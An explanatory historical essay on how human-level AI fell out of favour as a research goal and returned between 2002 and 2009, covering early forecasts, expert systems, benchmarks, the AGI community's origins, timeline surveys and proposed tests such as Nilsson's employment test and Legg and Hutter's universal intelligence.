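# The Return of Human-Level AI as a Goal, and What Tests in Games and Driving Show About Current Systems

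## The founders' aim and the turn to narrow systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Its founders, in the 1950s, wanted a machine that could do the full range of human mental work about as well as people do. That goal is now called human-level AI. Since the 2000s it has also been called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of that term vary.

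Most of the systems researchers built over the following half-century were narrow, meaning that each was built or trained for one task and could not do another without being rebuilt or retrained. A chess program may play very well and still be unable to play draughts. A general system would move between tasks as a person does, for example by playing a game of chess and then writing a letter about it.

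### The Dartmouth proposal and the early forecasts

The field of artificial intelligence got its name from a funding request. In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study by ten people. They requested $13,500, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.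 They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in two months.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the proposal does not define intelligence. He adds that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. McCarthy and his colleagues conceded that these machines might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

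Forecasts with deadlines soon followed. In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk written with Allen Newell, his partner on an early theorem-proving program. The blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), reprints the talk's four predictions. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Further off, in what he called "a visible future", he expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In the emails Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a colleague asked Simon for the reference.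 Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Minsky's predictions were nearly as bold. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." The problem was still unsolved a generation later, in the mid-1990s, and no machine had surpassed people in general intelligence by the time Minsky died in 2016.

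Some of the other famous quotations are misleading out of context or disputed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon's best-known prediction, that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", comes from a 1960 economic argument. Simon expected people to keep the advantage in face-to-face service and in jobs that involve dealing with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. His prediction about what machines would be capable of by 1980 was still wrong. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years." Minsky denied saying this, and the article's reliability is doubtful, since it also calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

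Not all researchers shared the founders' optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey with six early public statements and finds the surveyed researchers more pessimistic.

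The optimists' confidence came partly from chess. Many in the first generation believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them. Brooks adds a practical reason for starting with games. In the early 1960s, a computer-vision researcher had to print a photograph, wrap it round a rotating drum and read it point by point with a single light sensor, whereas entering and reporting chess moves took only a keyboard and a printer.

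Work on games also produced reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. For example, a draughts program might play thousands of games against itself, get a point for each win, and come to favour the moves that tended to precede wins.

### Why researchers turned to single tasks

Funders lost patience before most researchers did. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect. The government then cancelled its translation projects. Around 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI spending under a law that required it to favour military missions over basic research. In Britain a critical report by James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities.

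The histories that Muehlhauser compares differ on how bad this was. In one of them, the Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Both accounts could be right if the cuts fell mainly on open-ended research and spared work that had a customer.

The customers wanted expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford-based study of the field, says that hand-coded specialist knowledge "easily surpassed" the general-purpose problem-solvers that Simon and Newell had tried to build. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was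 about useful narrow products and hardly at all about human-level machines.

These products failed outside their domain. The standard example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked the doctor a fixed series of questions, matched the answers against its rules, and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, when used as intended, MYCIN outscored medical students and practising physicians and equalled specialists in bacterial disease. (The physicians' score is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task, used to judge a system.) In McCarthy's example of a failure, a user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient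 would most likely die long before then because the diarrhoea needs treatment first. McCarthy called MYCIN "brittle" because it had no representation of death, doctors or hospitals, and could not recognise that a case lay beyond its rules.

So a system could score as well as the specialists and still have a lethal gap in its knowledge. Experienced researchers were uneasy. They coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn of what inflated expectations might bring.

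The funding that lasted depended on evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the programme manager Charles Wayne with restarting American funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. They doubt that any other kind of programme could have won funding at the time. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how DARPA's version, the Common Task Framework, replaced grand claims about general intelligence with concrete problems, public data for building the systems, and a test on unseen data.

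That arrangement developed into the modern benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a measure of success, and a public ranking. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the measure is the share of test images that a system labels correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers can no longer use MNIST to tell good systems apart.

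Such a score supports only limited conclusions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error on the test images is a fair estimate of the error on new ones if the test images played no part in building the system, are independent samples from the same source, and are numerous enough. The score then supports a conclusion about further digits of the same kind, but not about letters or about digits on a muddy road sign. Generalisation, in the broad sense that matters for human-level AI, means doing well in situations that differ from those met in training. Inferring it from a benchmark requires further assumptions, which somebody has to defend.

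From the late 1980s, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a public repository made shared datasets easy to get, and ranking methods by their test performance became core practice in applied machine learning. Careers came to depend on these rankings. Meanwhile, the field was splitting up. Brooks counts at least twenty or thirty groups that found a common set of problems and left to start their own journals and conferences, where the reviewers all knew the history of those problems. A computer vision researcher could spend a whole career among people who reviewed vision papers.

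The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), write that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods." *Position* (2026) likewise objects that the field values marginal gains on leaderboards over ideas, and that small changes in a test can shift scores by more than the reported gains.

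### The case for the turn

The people who turned to narrow systems had good reasons. In 1966 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, and without shared tests, a funder could hardly tell whether such a project had made progress. In 1969 the Bell Labs engineer John Pierce complained that work on speech recognition amounted to an experience and not an experiment. Scored tests addressed this complaint. Researchers at first grumbled about being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour, which made research faster because they could measure their progress without waiting for the official evaluation.

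Others thought applied work was more worthwhile. In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson compares human-level AI to an unclimbed peak and describes climbers who gave up the ascent because it was "nobler and more important" to use their equipment to help people along the way. Many more went down into the "green valleys" of biology, business and defence, where the new methods worked well. By 1994 the field's plans reflected this shift. AAAI (1994), the American professional society for AI, proposed four kinds of high-impact system: simulators, information specialists, project coaches and robot teams.

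Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were competent only in particular areas, and expected the field to shift back. Brooks insists that general intelligence was always the goal, and that people worked on toy problems because they could make progress on those with the tools they had. He is talking about what researchers hoped for, whereas Nilsson was describing the programs they built. The harder disagreement is over whether narrow successes add up to progress toward general intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the belief that they do the "first-step fallacy", and MYCIN is a fair illustration of it. The best evidence that they can came later, from an image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Its benchmark was very narrow, but it became the showcase for deep learning, the training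 of many-layered neural networks, on which today's much broader systems rest.

### Moravec's paradox

Work on narrow systems revealed a pattern that people still use to guess what machines will do next. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Erdil (2024) gives an example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads, but it took until the 2010s for programs to match people at the easy task of marking out each cat in a photograph.

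Moravec's explanation was that evolution had refined seeing and moving over a billion years, so they feel effortless even though they are enormously complicated. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is recent and seems difficult only because people are bad at it. If he is right, machines should master board games early and driving late, since a driver must constantly see, predict and steer among other people.

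The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines (playing noughts and crosses, measuring how bright an image is), and plenty are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Because nobody discusses these, he argues, the tasks that remain are bound to show the paradox. He also points out that computer vision was the standard example of a problem that would stay hard until performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that mostly existed before Moravec's book.

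Narayanan thinks it is more useful to distinguish closed domains, such as chess, which have complete rules and immediate feedback, from open ones, which have neither. Chess is abstract and closed, while driving is physical and open, so both explanations predict the same result for games and driving, and the order in which machines mastered them cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Language models and harnesses

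Language models have done the most to make the distinction between narrow and general systems less clear. They are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and often images, which a user can prompt to do many tasks. A reader of Language Log recounts that Claude Shannon tried a small version of the underlying task, predicting text, at home with his wife Mary. He hid a passage from a detective story and had her guess it letter by letter, correcting her when she was wrong. She got 89 of 129 letters right, because anyone fluent in English knows a great deal about what tends to come next. A language model acquires this sort of knowledge from its training text. The same model can then translate a recipe and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula without retraining, which no expert system could do.

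A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces output. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. In a video game, the harness might send the model a picture of the screen along with notes saved from earlier, receive the answer "go left", and press the button for left. If the harness also supplies a map of the level, the game is easier, so the score reflects both the model and the harness.

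## How the aim returned between 2002 and 2009

Researchers began to state human-level AI openly as a goal again in the early 2000s, well before language models could do much. Two groups revived the goal, at first largely separately. The first were established researchers, including Minsky, McCarthy and Nilsson, who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's purpose. The second were newcomers, several of whom ran small software companies. They named the goal artificial general intelligence and started their own conferences. Pei Wang of Temple University, a member of the second group, dates the revival to roughly 2004 to 2007 in his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which he still updates. The groundwork began in 2002.

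### The St Thomas meeting

In April 2002 twenty people met on St Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands, to discuss how to give a machine common sense. Marvin Minsky opened the discussion, and the participants included Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham and Push Singh, a doctoral student at MIT. In their report on the meeting, *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) complained that most researchers had retreated from the field's old ambition. Each had instead "developed some special technique" that dealt well with one class of problem and poorly with almost everything else.

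They thought the field lacked both a theory of which technique suits which problem and an architecture, or overall design, that could switch techniques when one failed.

Minsky proposed a theory that sorts problems by how many causes are at work and how large an effect each has. Statistical methods suit the problem of telling whether a patch of a photograph shows skin or cloud, because the answer depends on a great many pixels, none of which matters much by itself. Formal logic is better for checking whether a computer program works correctly, since that can depend on a single bit. Reasoning by analogy with past cases falls somewhere between the two.

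Minsky and Sloman presented similar architectures in which higher layers monitor lower ones. The lowest layer reacts, the next one plans, and the layers above detect when a plan is failing and switch to another way of thinking. Suppose the machine's goal is to get a toy block that it cannot reach, and reasoning about space gives no solution. A "critic", a part of the program that recognises a particular kind of failure, then switches the machine to reasoning about people, and the machine asks someone to pass the block. If that person wants the block too, the machine might offer a trade.

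Singh suggested developing this in a simulated world where two children play with blocks, since even that requires reasoning about space, bodies and other people's intentions. Sloman wanted to measure progress with a graded series of short scenes. In the first, a person climbs a ladder and fetches a box from a high shelf. In later scenes, the ladder is in the wrong place, is too short or has loose rungs, and the machine must also answer questions. If asked why it is climbing, it should say that it wants the box. "To get to the top of the ladder" would be true but would miss the point of the question.

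The participants argued over where the machine's knowledge would come from. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had built a database of more than a million common-sense facts and rules, and Lenat estimated that an adult's common sense might need 100 million. The alternative was a "baby machine", which starts with very little knowledge and learns from experience. Minsky objected that baby-machine projects had all made little progress because nobody yet knew how to design the learning.

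The view of AI that participants took at St Thomas was a fair description of the field in 2002, but a poor guide to what would work later. Language models start with no facts about the world and learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. They also rely mostly on one kind of neural network, although the participants had agreed that no single technique could handle a wide enough range of problems.

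### McCarthy's common sense informatic situation

McCarthy held much the same view about single techniques. In 2002 he, Minsky and eight others published a paper that, according to Storry's (2007) summary, calls common-sense reasoning too hard for any one AI method. McCarthy had given a fuller diagnosis before the revival, in a 1996 invited talk that he wrote up as *From Here to Human-Level AI*. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper only in 2007.

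McCarthy blamed slow progress partly on the demand to exploit what had already been discovered, which had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people still did part of the work. In a 1998 version of the talk, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he added that such redefinitions impeded progress, especially by students.

People kept the job of deciding what matters. An astronomer who calculates a comet's orbit decides beforehand to include gravity and leave out the push from gas escaping the comet. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation, in which a person has fixed in advance the phenomena that the reasoning will take into account. He thought almost all experimental work in AI, and maybe all of it, had taken place in such situations. MYCIN fits the description, since its rules covered bacteria and antibiotics but not a patient's death from dehydration.

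People, by contrast, are usually in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation. They know only some of the facts, and nothing limits in advance which facts may be relevant. He illustrated this with a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A marking program might need facts as different as the law of falling bodies and what janitors tend to know, so nobody could give it a complete list.

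McCarthy wanted to extend mathematical logic until it could handle such situations, and he listed the abilities that a program would need:

- **Nonmonotonic reasoning**, which means drawing conclusions that new information can overturn. A travel agent does not tell customers to wear clothes on the plane, although airlines require it. A planning program must likewise assume that the conditions nobody mentioned are met, until it has evidence that they are not.
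- **Elaboration tolerance**, the ability to add a fact without restating the whole problem. Someone who has worked out how to time the barometer's fall can then consider how accurate the stopwatch is.
- **Approximate concepts**. For many rocks there is no fact about whether they belong to Mount Everest, yet it is certain that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953.
- **Introspection**, so that a program can examine its own state and judge how well it is using its thinking time.

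McCarthy's account of what was missing was stronger than his plan for supplying it. He called the success of nonmonotonic logic moderate. In 1959 he had proposed giving programs advice as plain statements, and he admitted that almost forty years later neither he nor anyone else had managed to get a start on it. He thought the neural networks he knew were too primitive to run into these problems, but he expected more ambitious ones to face them.

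McCarthy was also much more careful about predicting dates than the founders had been in the 1950s and 1960s. In the abstract of the published version, McCarthy (2007) wrote that human-level AI needed new ideas and would take "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years", though he was inclined to bet on the 21st century. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, written for a talk two years earlier, McCarthy (2005) had given a concrete measure of how far AI still had to go: no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the web.

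### Nilsson, Grand Challenge 5 and the 2009 special issue

Nilsson, who had predicted in 1995 that the field would swing back towards general systems, argued for that shift again in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. He thought the field lacked a system that people could teach. He proposed that researchers give a program a modest set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, then train it for one job after another and measure its progress with an "employment test". In lecture slides from 2008, he listed this as one of several routes, alongside simulating evolution, simulating simple animals and modelling the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. For the neocortex route, he named Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later became central to deep learning. Nilsson wrote that "we'll have to wait and see" which route would succeed.

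In Britain, Sloman moderated Grand Challenge 5, one of several long-range proposals that UK computing researchers were discussing. It aimed as much to understand people as to build machines. Sloman wrote in *The Architecture of Brain and Mind* (2004) that researchers understood little about how decisions, beliefs and plans relate to the physical processes in a brain. Scanners could show which areas were active while someone made a decision, but not how the decision came about.

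Sloman compared the problem to a personal computer that can run either Windows or Linux on the same circuits. Someone who studied only the circuits would learn little about the software. He therefore proposed to build a robot that combined many mental abilities, and to show in parallel that brain-like mechanisms could produce those abilities. He thought this could be done in 15 to 20 years, though he did not expect a robot with a complete artificial brain in the foreseeable future.

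Four years later, in slides with the same title, Furber (2008) described the target as a robot whose behaviour would match an infant's "in some sense". By 2010, according to the University of Stirling, the European Union had made large sums available for cognition research, while Leslie Smith, a Stirling researcher, was still proposing ways to advance the British project.

In July 2009 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the subject. In *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, guest editors Beal and Winston (2009) described the goals as human-like breadth, flexibility and resilience, which narrow systems lacked. Researchers were combining various approaches to reach these goals, and each of the issue's four papers took a different one. Seven years after St Thomas, the established researchers agreed fairly well on what was missing, but there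 was still little agreement on how to build it.

### The newcomers and their search for a name

The second group formed around Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and software entrepreneur. He had been interested in what he privately called "real AI" since childhood, and he took a doctorate in mathematics partly because university AI had so little to do with it. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that building a community had seemed hopeless until about 2002, when he sensed that attitudes were ready to shift. He said frankly that one of his main motives was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

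Goertzel started with a book of chapters by researchers working on general intelligence, which he edited with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to the alternatives.

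Peter Voss, another of the newcomers, remembers choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg. In the account reproduced in *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), he says that just after 2000 he and a few others judged that hardware and science had advanced enough to return to AI's original goal, and they found about a dozen researchers working in that direction. The two versions divide the credit differently, but both give Legg and Goertzel central roles.

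Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase before any of them, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers. He meant systems, conscious or not, that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory or planning a battle. Goertzel learned of the article only some years after choosing his title. He and Gubrud lived fairly near each other but did not meet until the 2009 AGI conference, so Gubrud's earlier use seems not to have influenced the group that spread the phrase.

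Goertzel rejected the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that all other AI was weak, which did not fit a program like Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether computers can have minds. "AGI" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", or general intelligence, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that "general" was not quite right, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

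Goertzel (2007) also disliked the established researchers' phrase "human-level". He thought it set the goal too low, because people are probably not very intelligent compared with all the minds that could exist. He also found it ambiguous. It is clear enough what makes a machine human-like, but much less clear what would put a mind quite unlike ours at our level. For instance, no single level would describe a machine that was far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at recognising faces.

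The second objection is more serious, and it applies to any test that reduces a system's abilities to one number. Even so, people are the only known example of broad intelligence, so they are the obvious standard for machines. Goertzel himself used "human-level AI" in the title of his survey on the subject.

Springer eventually published the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). Goertzel gives the year as 2005 and Wang as 2006, while bibliographies usually date it 2007. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that research explicitly aimed at engineering general intelligence in the short term had kept a low profile and never had a name. They said this aim set it apart from ordinary AI research.

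### Where the two groups met

The groups had links before the book appeared. In March 2004 a member of SL4, a mailing list for futurists, posted the notice of a McCarthy talk called *Towards Human-level AI*. That October AAAI, the American AI society, ran a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research", one of eight it held that weekend. The chairs, Nicholas Cassimatis and Patrick Winston, later co-edited the 2009 special issue.

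The newcomers took part on the same terms as everyone else. *Novamente* (Looks, Goertzel and Pennachin, 2004) presented the design that Goertzel's company was developing, and the AAAI list of papers also includes Wang's "Toward a Unified Artificial Intelligence".

Wang's title went against the theme of the meeting. In his later introduction to the field, Wang describes three strategies that researchers have followed. Some develop separate abilities with different techniques and then connect them, which is difficult when the techniques are incompatible. Others design the overall architecture first and then fill in the modules, so they have to decide how to divide up the mind and coordinate its parts. Wang prefers the third strategy, which is to start with a single technique and extend it step by step, but this depends on finding one versatile enough. The participants at St Thomas had ruled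 out this strategy.

Goertzel met Bruce Klein, a futurist, in the mid-2000s. Klein's main interest was human immortality, and Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems in the way. Investors were hard to convince, so the two decided to draw more attention to AGI as a field first. In May 2006 they held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which about 40 researchers attended. Klein and Goertzel made it free to attract the right people and paid for it themselves, with Klein contributing most of the money.

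The guests included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, who came from established institutions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis, who were outspoken futurists. Goertzel had expected a wide gap between the two groups but found a small one. He told Muehlhauser that many AI researchers had ambitions, and even projects, in general intelligence that they kept quiet about for fear of damaging their reputations.

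The first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and there has been one every year since. A journal started in 2009. Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about methods because he thought earlier discussions had tied the goal too closely to particular approaches. This made room for people with roots in the older tradition. Paul Rosenbloom had worked on Soar, a long-running attempt to build a general architecture for the mind, and Selmer Bringsjord used logic much as McCarthy did. Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of ideal intelligence built on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

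### The survey at the 2009 conference

At the second conference, in March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues asked participants when they expected machines to reach human level. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports answers from 21 people. Eleven were in academia, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

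The survey covered four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human ability. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Respondents agreed that superhuman ability would not come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-quality science would come before the Turing test, since a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another expected the third-grade milestone to come early, because better language processing might let a program pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child. This anticipated a gap that OpenAI described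 in 2023, when it reported that its language model GPT-4 performed at human level on various academic exams but was less capable than people in many real situations.

The survey also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The median dates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought so much money would slow progress, because researchers would become administrators. Goertzel and his colleagues considered these doubts sincere, since the respondents stood to gain from the money. Most respondents preferred combining several techniques to relying on one.

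The survey's respondents did not agree on the dangers. They were asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four put the chance above 60% in all three cases.

These answers show what committed people believed in 2009, but they are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. The sample was tiny, and Goertzel, who chaired the conference series, surveyed its attendees, who AI Impacts notes were probably unusually optimistic about AGI. The question was also vague, since a "Turing test" can last five minutes or much longer, though the organisers told respondents who asked to assume an hour. Expertise may not have helped much either. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and that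 their forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts.

In a 2006 poll, however, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. The poll took place at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer study. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. They report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that the audience included all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, along with DARPA-funded graduate students and a few theorists.

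Goertzel and his colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll. That is hard to accept, since only 18% of the Dartmouth audience expected success within 50 years. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, because a machine could pass for a person in conversation without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. But much of it probably reflects who was polled.

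### What the revival achieved, and why most of the field ignored it

By 2009 the revival had produced designs, test scenes and a community, but no machine with anything like the intended abilities. Minsky wrote in his April 2008 slides, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that four-year-olds can. Six years earlier, at St Thomas, the target had been the abilities of a child of four or five. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the AGI field had seen only modest successes. The more visible technical progress of those years came from competitions outside both groups, such as DARPA's races for driverless cars and, from 2005, a contest for programs that could play unfamiliar games from their rules.

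Established researchers did not act as if they had found the answer either. HPCwire's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* (December 2009) reported that some of the field's pioneers were preparing a "do-over" of the whole idea of AI. EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011) describes a symposium that year on the original goals of AI, where the opening discussion was still about why research had gone astray.

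Most AI researchers paid little attention to the goal of human-level AI. Goertzel estimated in 2007 that at an AI conference of 2,000 people, perhaps 50 wanted to talk about human-level intelligence, and he counted that as progress. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel wrote in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) that the goal still took up only a fraction of the field's efforts.

Minsky and McCarthy blamed incentives. Minsky wrote that a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for finding what is wrong with a theory, whereas an AI researcher conceals limitations to keep investors. This is partly right, but the researchers who stayed away also had good reasons. The founders' forecasts had failed publicly, and funding had fallen as a result. Some of the new movement's supporters also hoped for immortality, which probably did not reassure cautious academics. In the introduction to the Bethesda proceedings,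 Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections, including that special-purpose systems work better, that it was too early to start and that AGI was all hype. The objection about special-purpose systems was largely correct for the systems that existed in 2009.

The lack of a shared test probably did as much harm. By then a machine-learning researcher could show that a new method was better by running it on a public dataset. Researchers working on general intelligence had no comparable test, and because their conferences were open to every method, their projects were even harder to compare. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the community's first joint roadmap, came out four years after the Memphis conference.

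Goertzel predicted in 2007 that interest in AGI would revive across the field within 5 to 15 years, and that one exciting result would be enough to make people "jump all over it". He was about right on the timing. Deep learning began to produce striking results in 2012, which raised hopes of human-level AI again. But the results came from mainstream researchers who had spent years competing on narrow benchmarks, not from the AGI conferences.

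## Definitions and tests proposed for human-level ability

The Turing test was half a century old when the revival began, and hardly anyone working on general intelligence used it. To pass for a person in typed conversation, a machine has to hide its strengths, for example by doing arithmetic slowly and making typing mistakes. People can fail too. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a judge who mistook a human participant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare." The test is also pass or fail, so researchers whose programs are nowhere near passing can't use it to measure their progress.

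From 2005 onwards researchers proposed several replacements.

### The employment test

Nilsson's employment test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult. His reply, reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) gives 22 sample jobs from an official list of more than 1,500, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor.

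The score depends heavily on how the list is drawn up. Imagine a town with 1,000 workers in five jobs, and a system that can do anything people do at a computer but has no body.

| Job | Workers | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 10 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 90 | Yes |
| Computer programmer | 100 | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 200 | No |
| Retail salesperson | 600 | No |

The system can do three of the five jobs, or 60%. But only 200 of the 1,000 workers hold those three jobs, so it scores 20% when jobs are weighted by number of workers. If the town's statisticians split "computer programmer" into web, game and database programmers, the list has seven jobs and the system can do five of them, so its score by job title rises to 71% even though the system has not changed. A claim that a machine can do 60% of jobs therefore means little without the list of jobs and the weight given to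 each.

Nilsson's criterion was the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone automates it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. This sensibly keeps wages, laws and customers' tastes out of the measurement, but the capability then has to be tested. *What is AGI?*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

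Exams written for people may also mislead when machines take them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that exam designers assume every candidate shares the basic features of human intelligence. For instance, an exam for paralegals need not check whether the candidate will remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a whole process rather than just taking over the worker's part in it. A dishwashing machine does most of the scrubbing but leaves a person to clear, load and stack, and it is hard to say what fraction of a human dishwasher's job the machine does.

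A larger problem with the test is that 1,500 separate programs, one for each job, would score 100%. Nilsson wanted a single system that could be taught new jobs, but the score does not show whether a new job took the machine a week of instruction or its engineers ten years of work. Paid work nonetheless remained a popular yardstick and reappears in company definitions of AGI.

### Universal intelligence

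Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human jobs or culture. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this mathematically using the set-up of reinforcement learning, in which the agent chooses an action at each step and the environment returns an observation and a reward.

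One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

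- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
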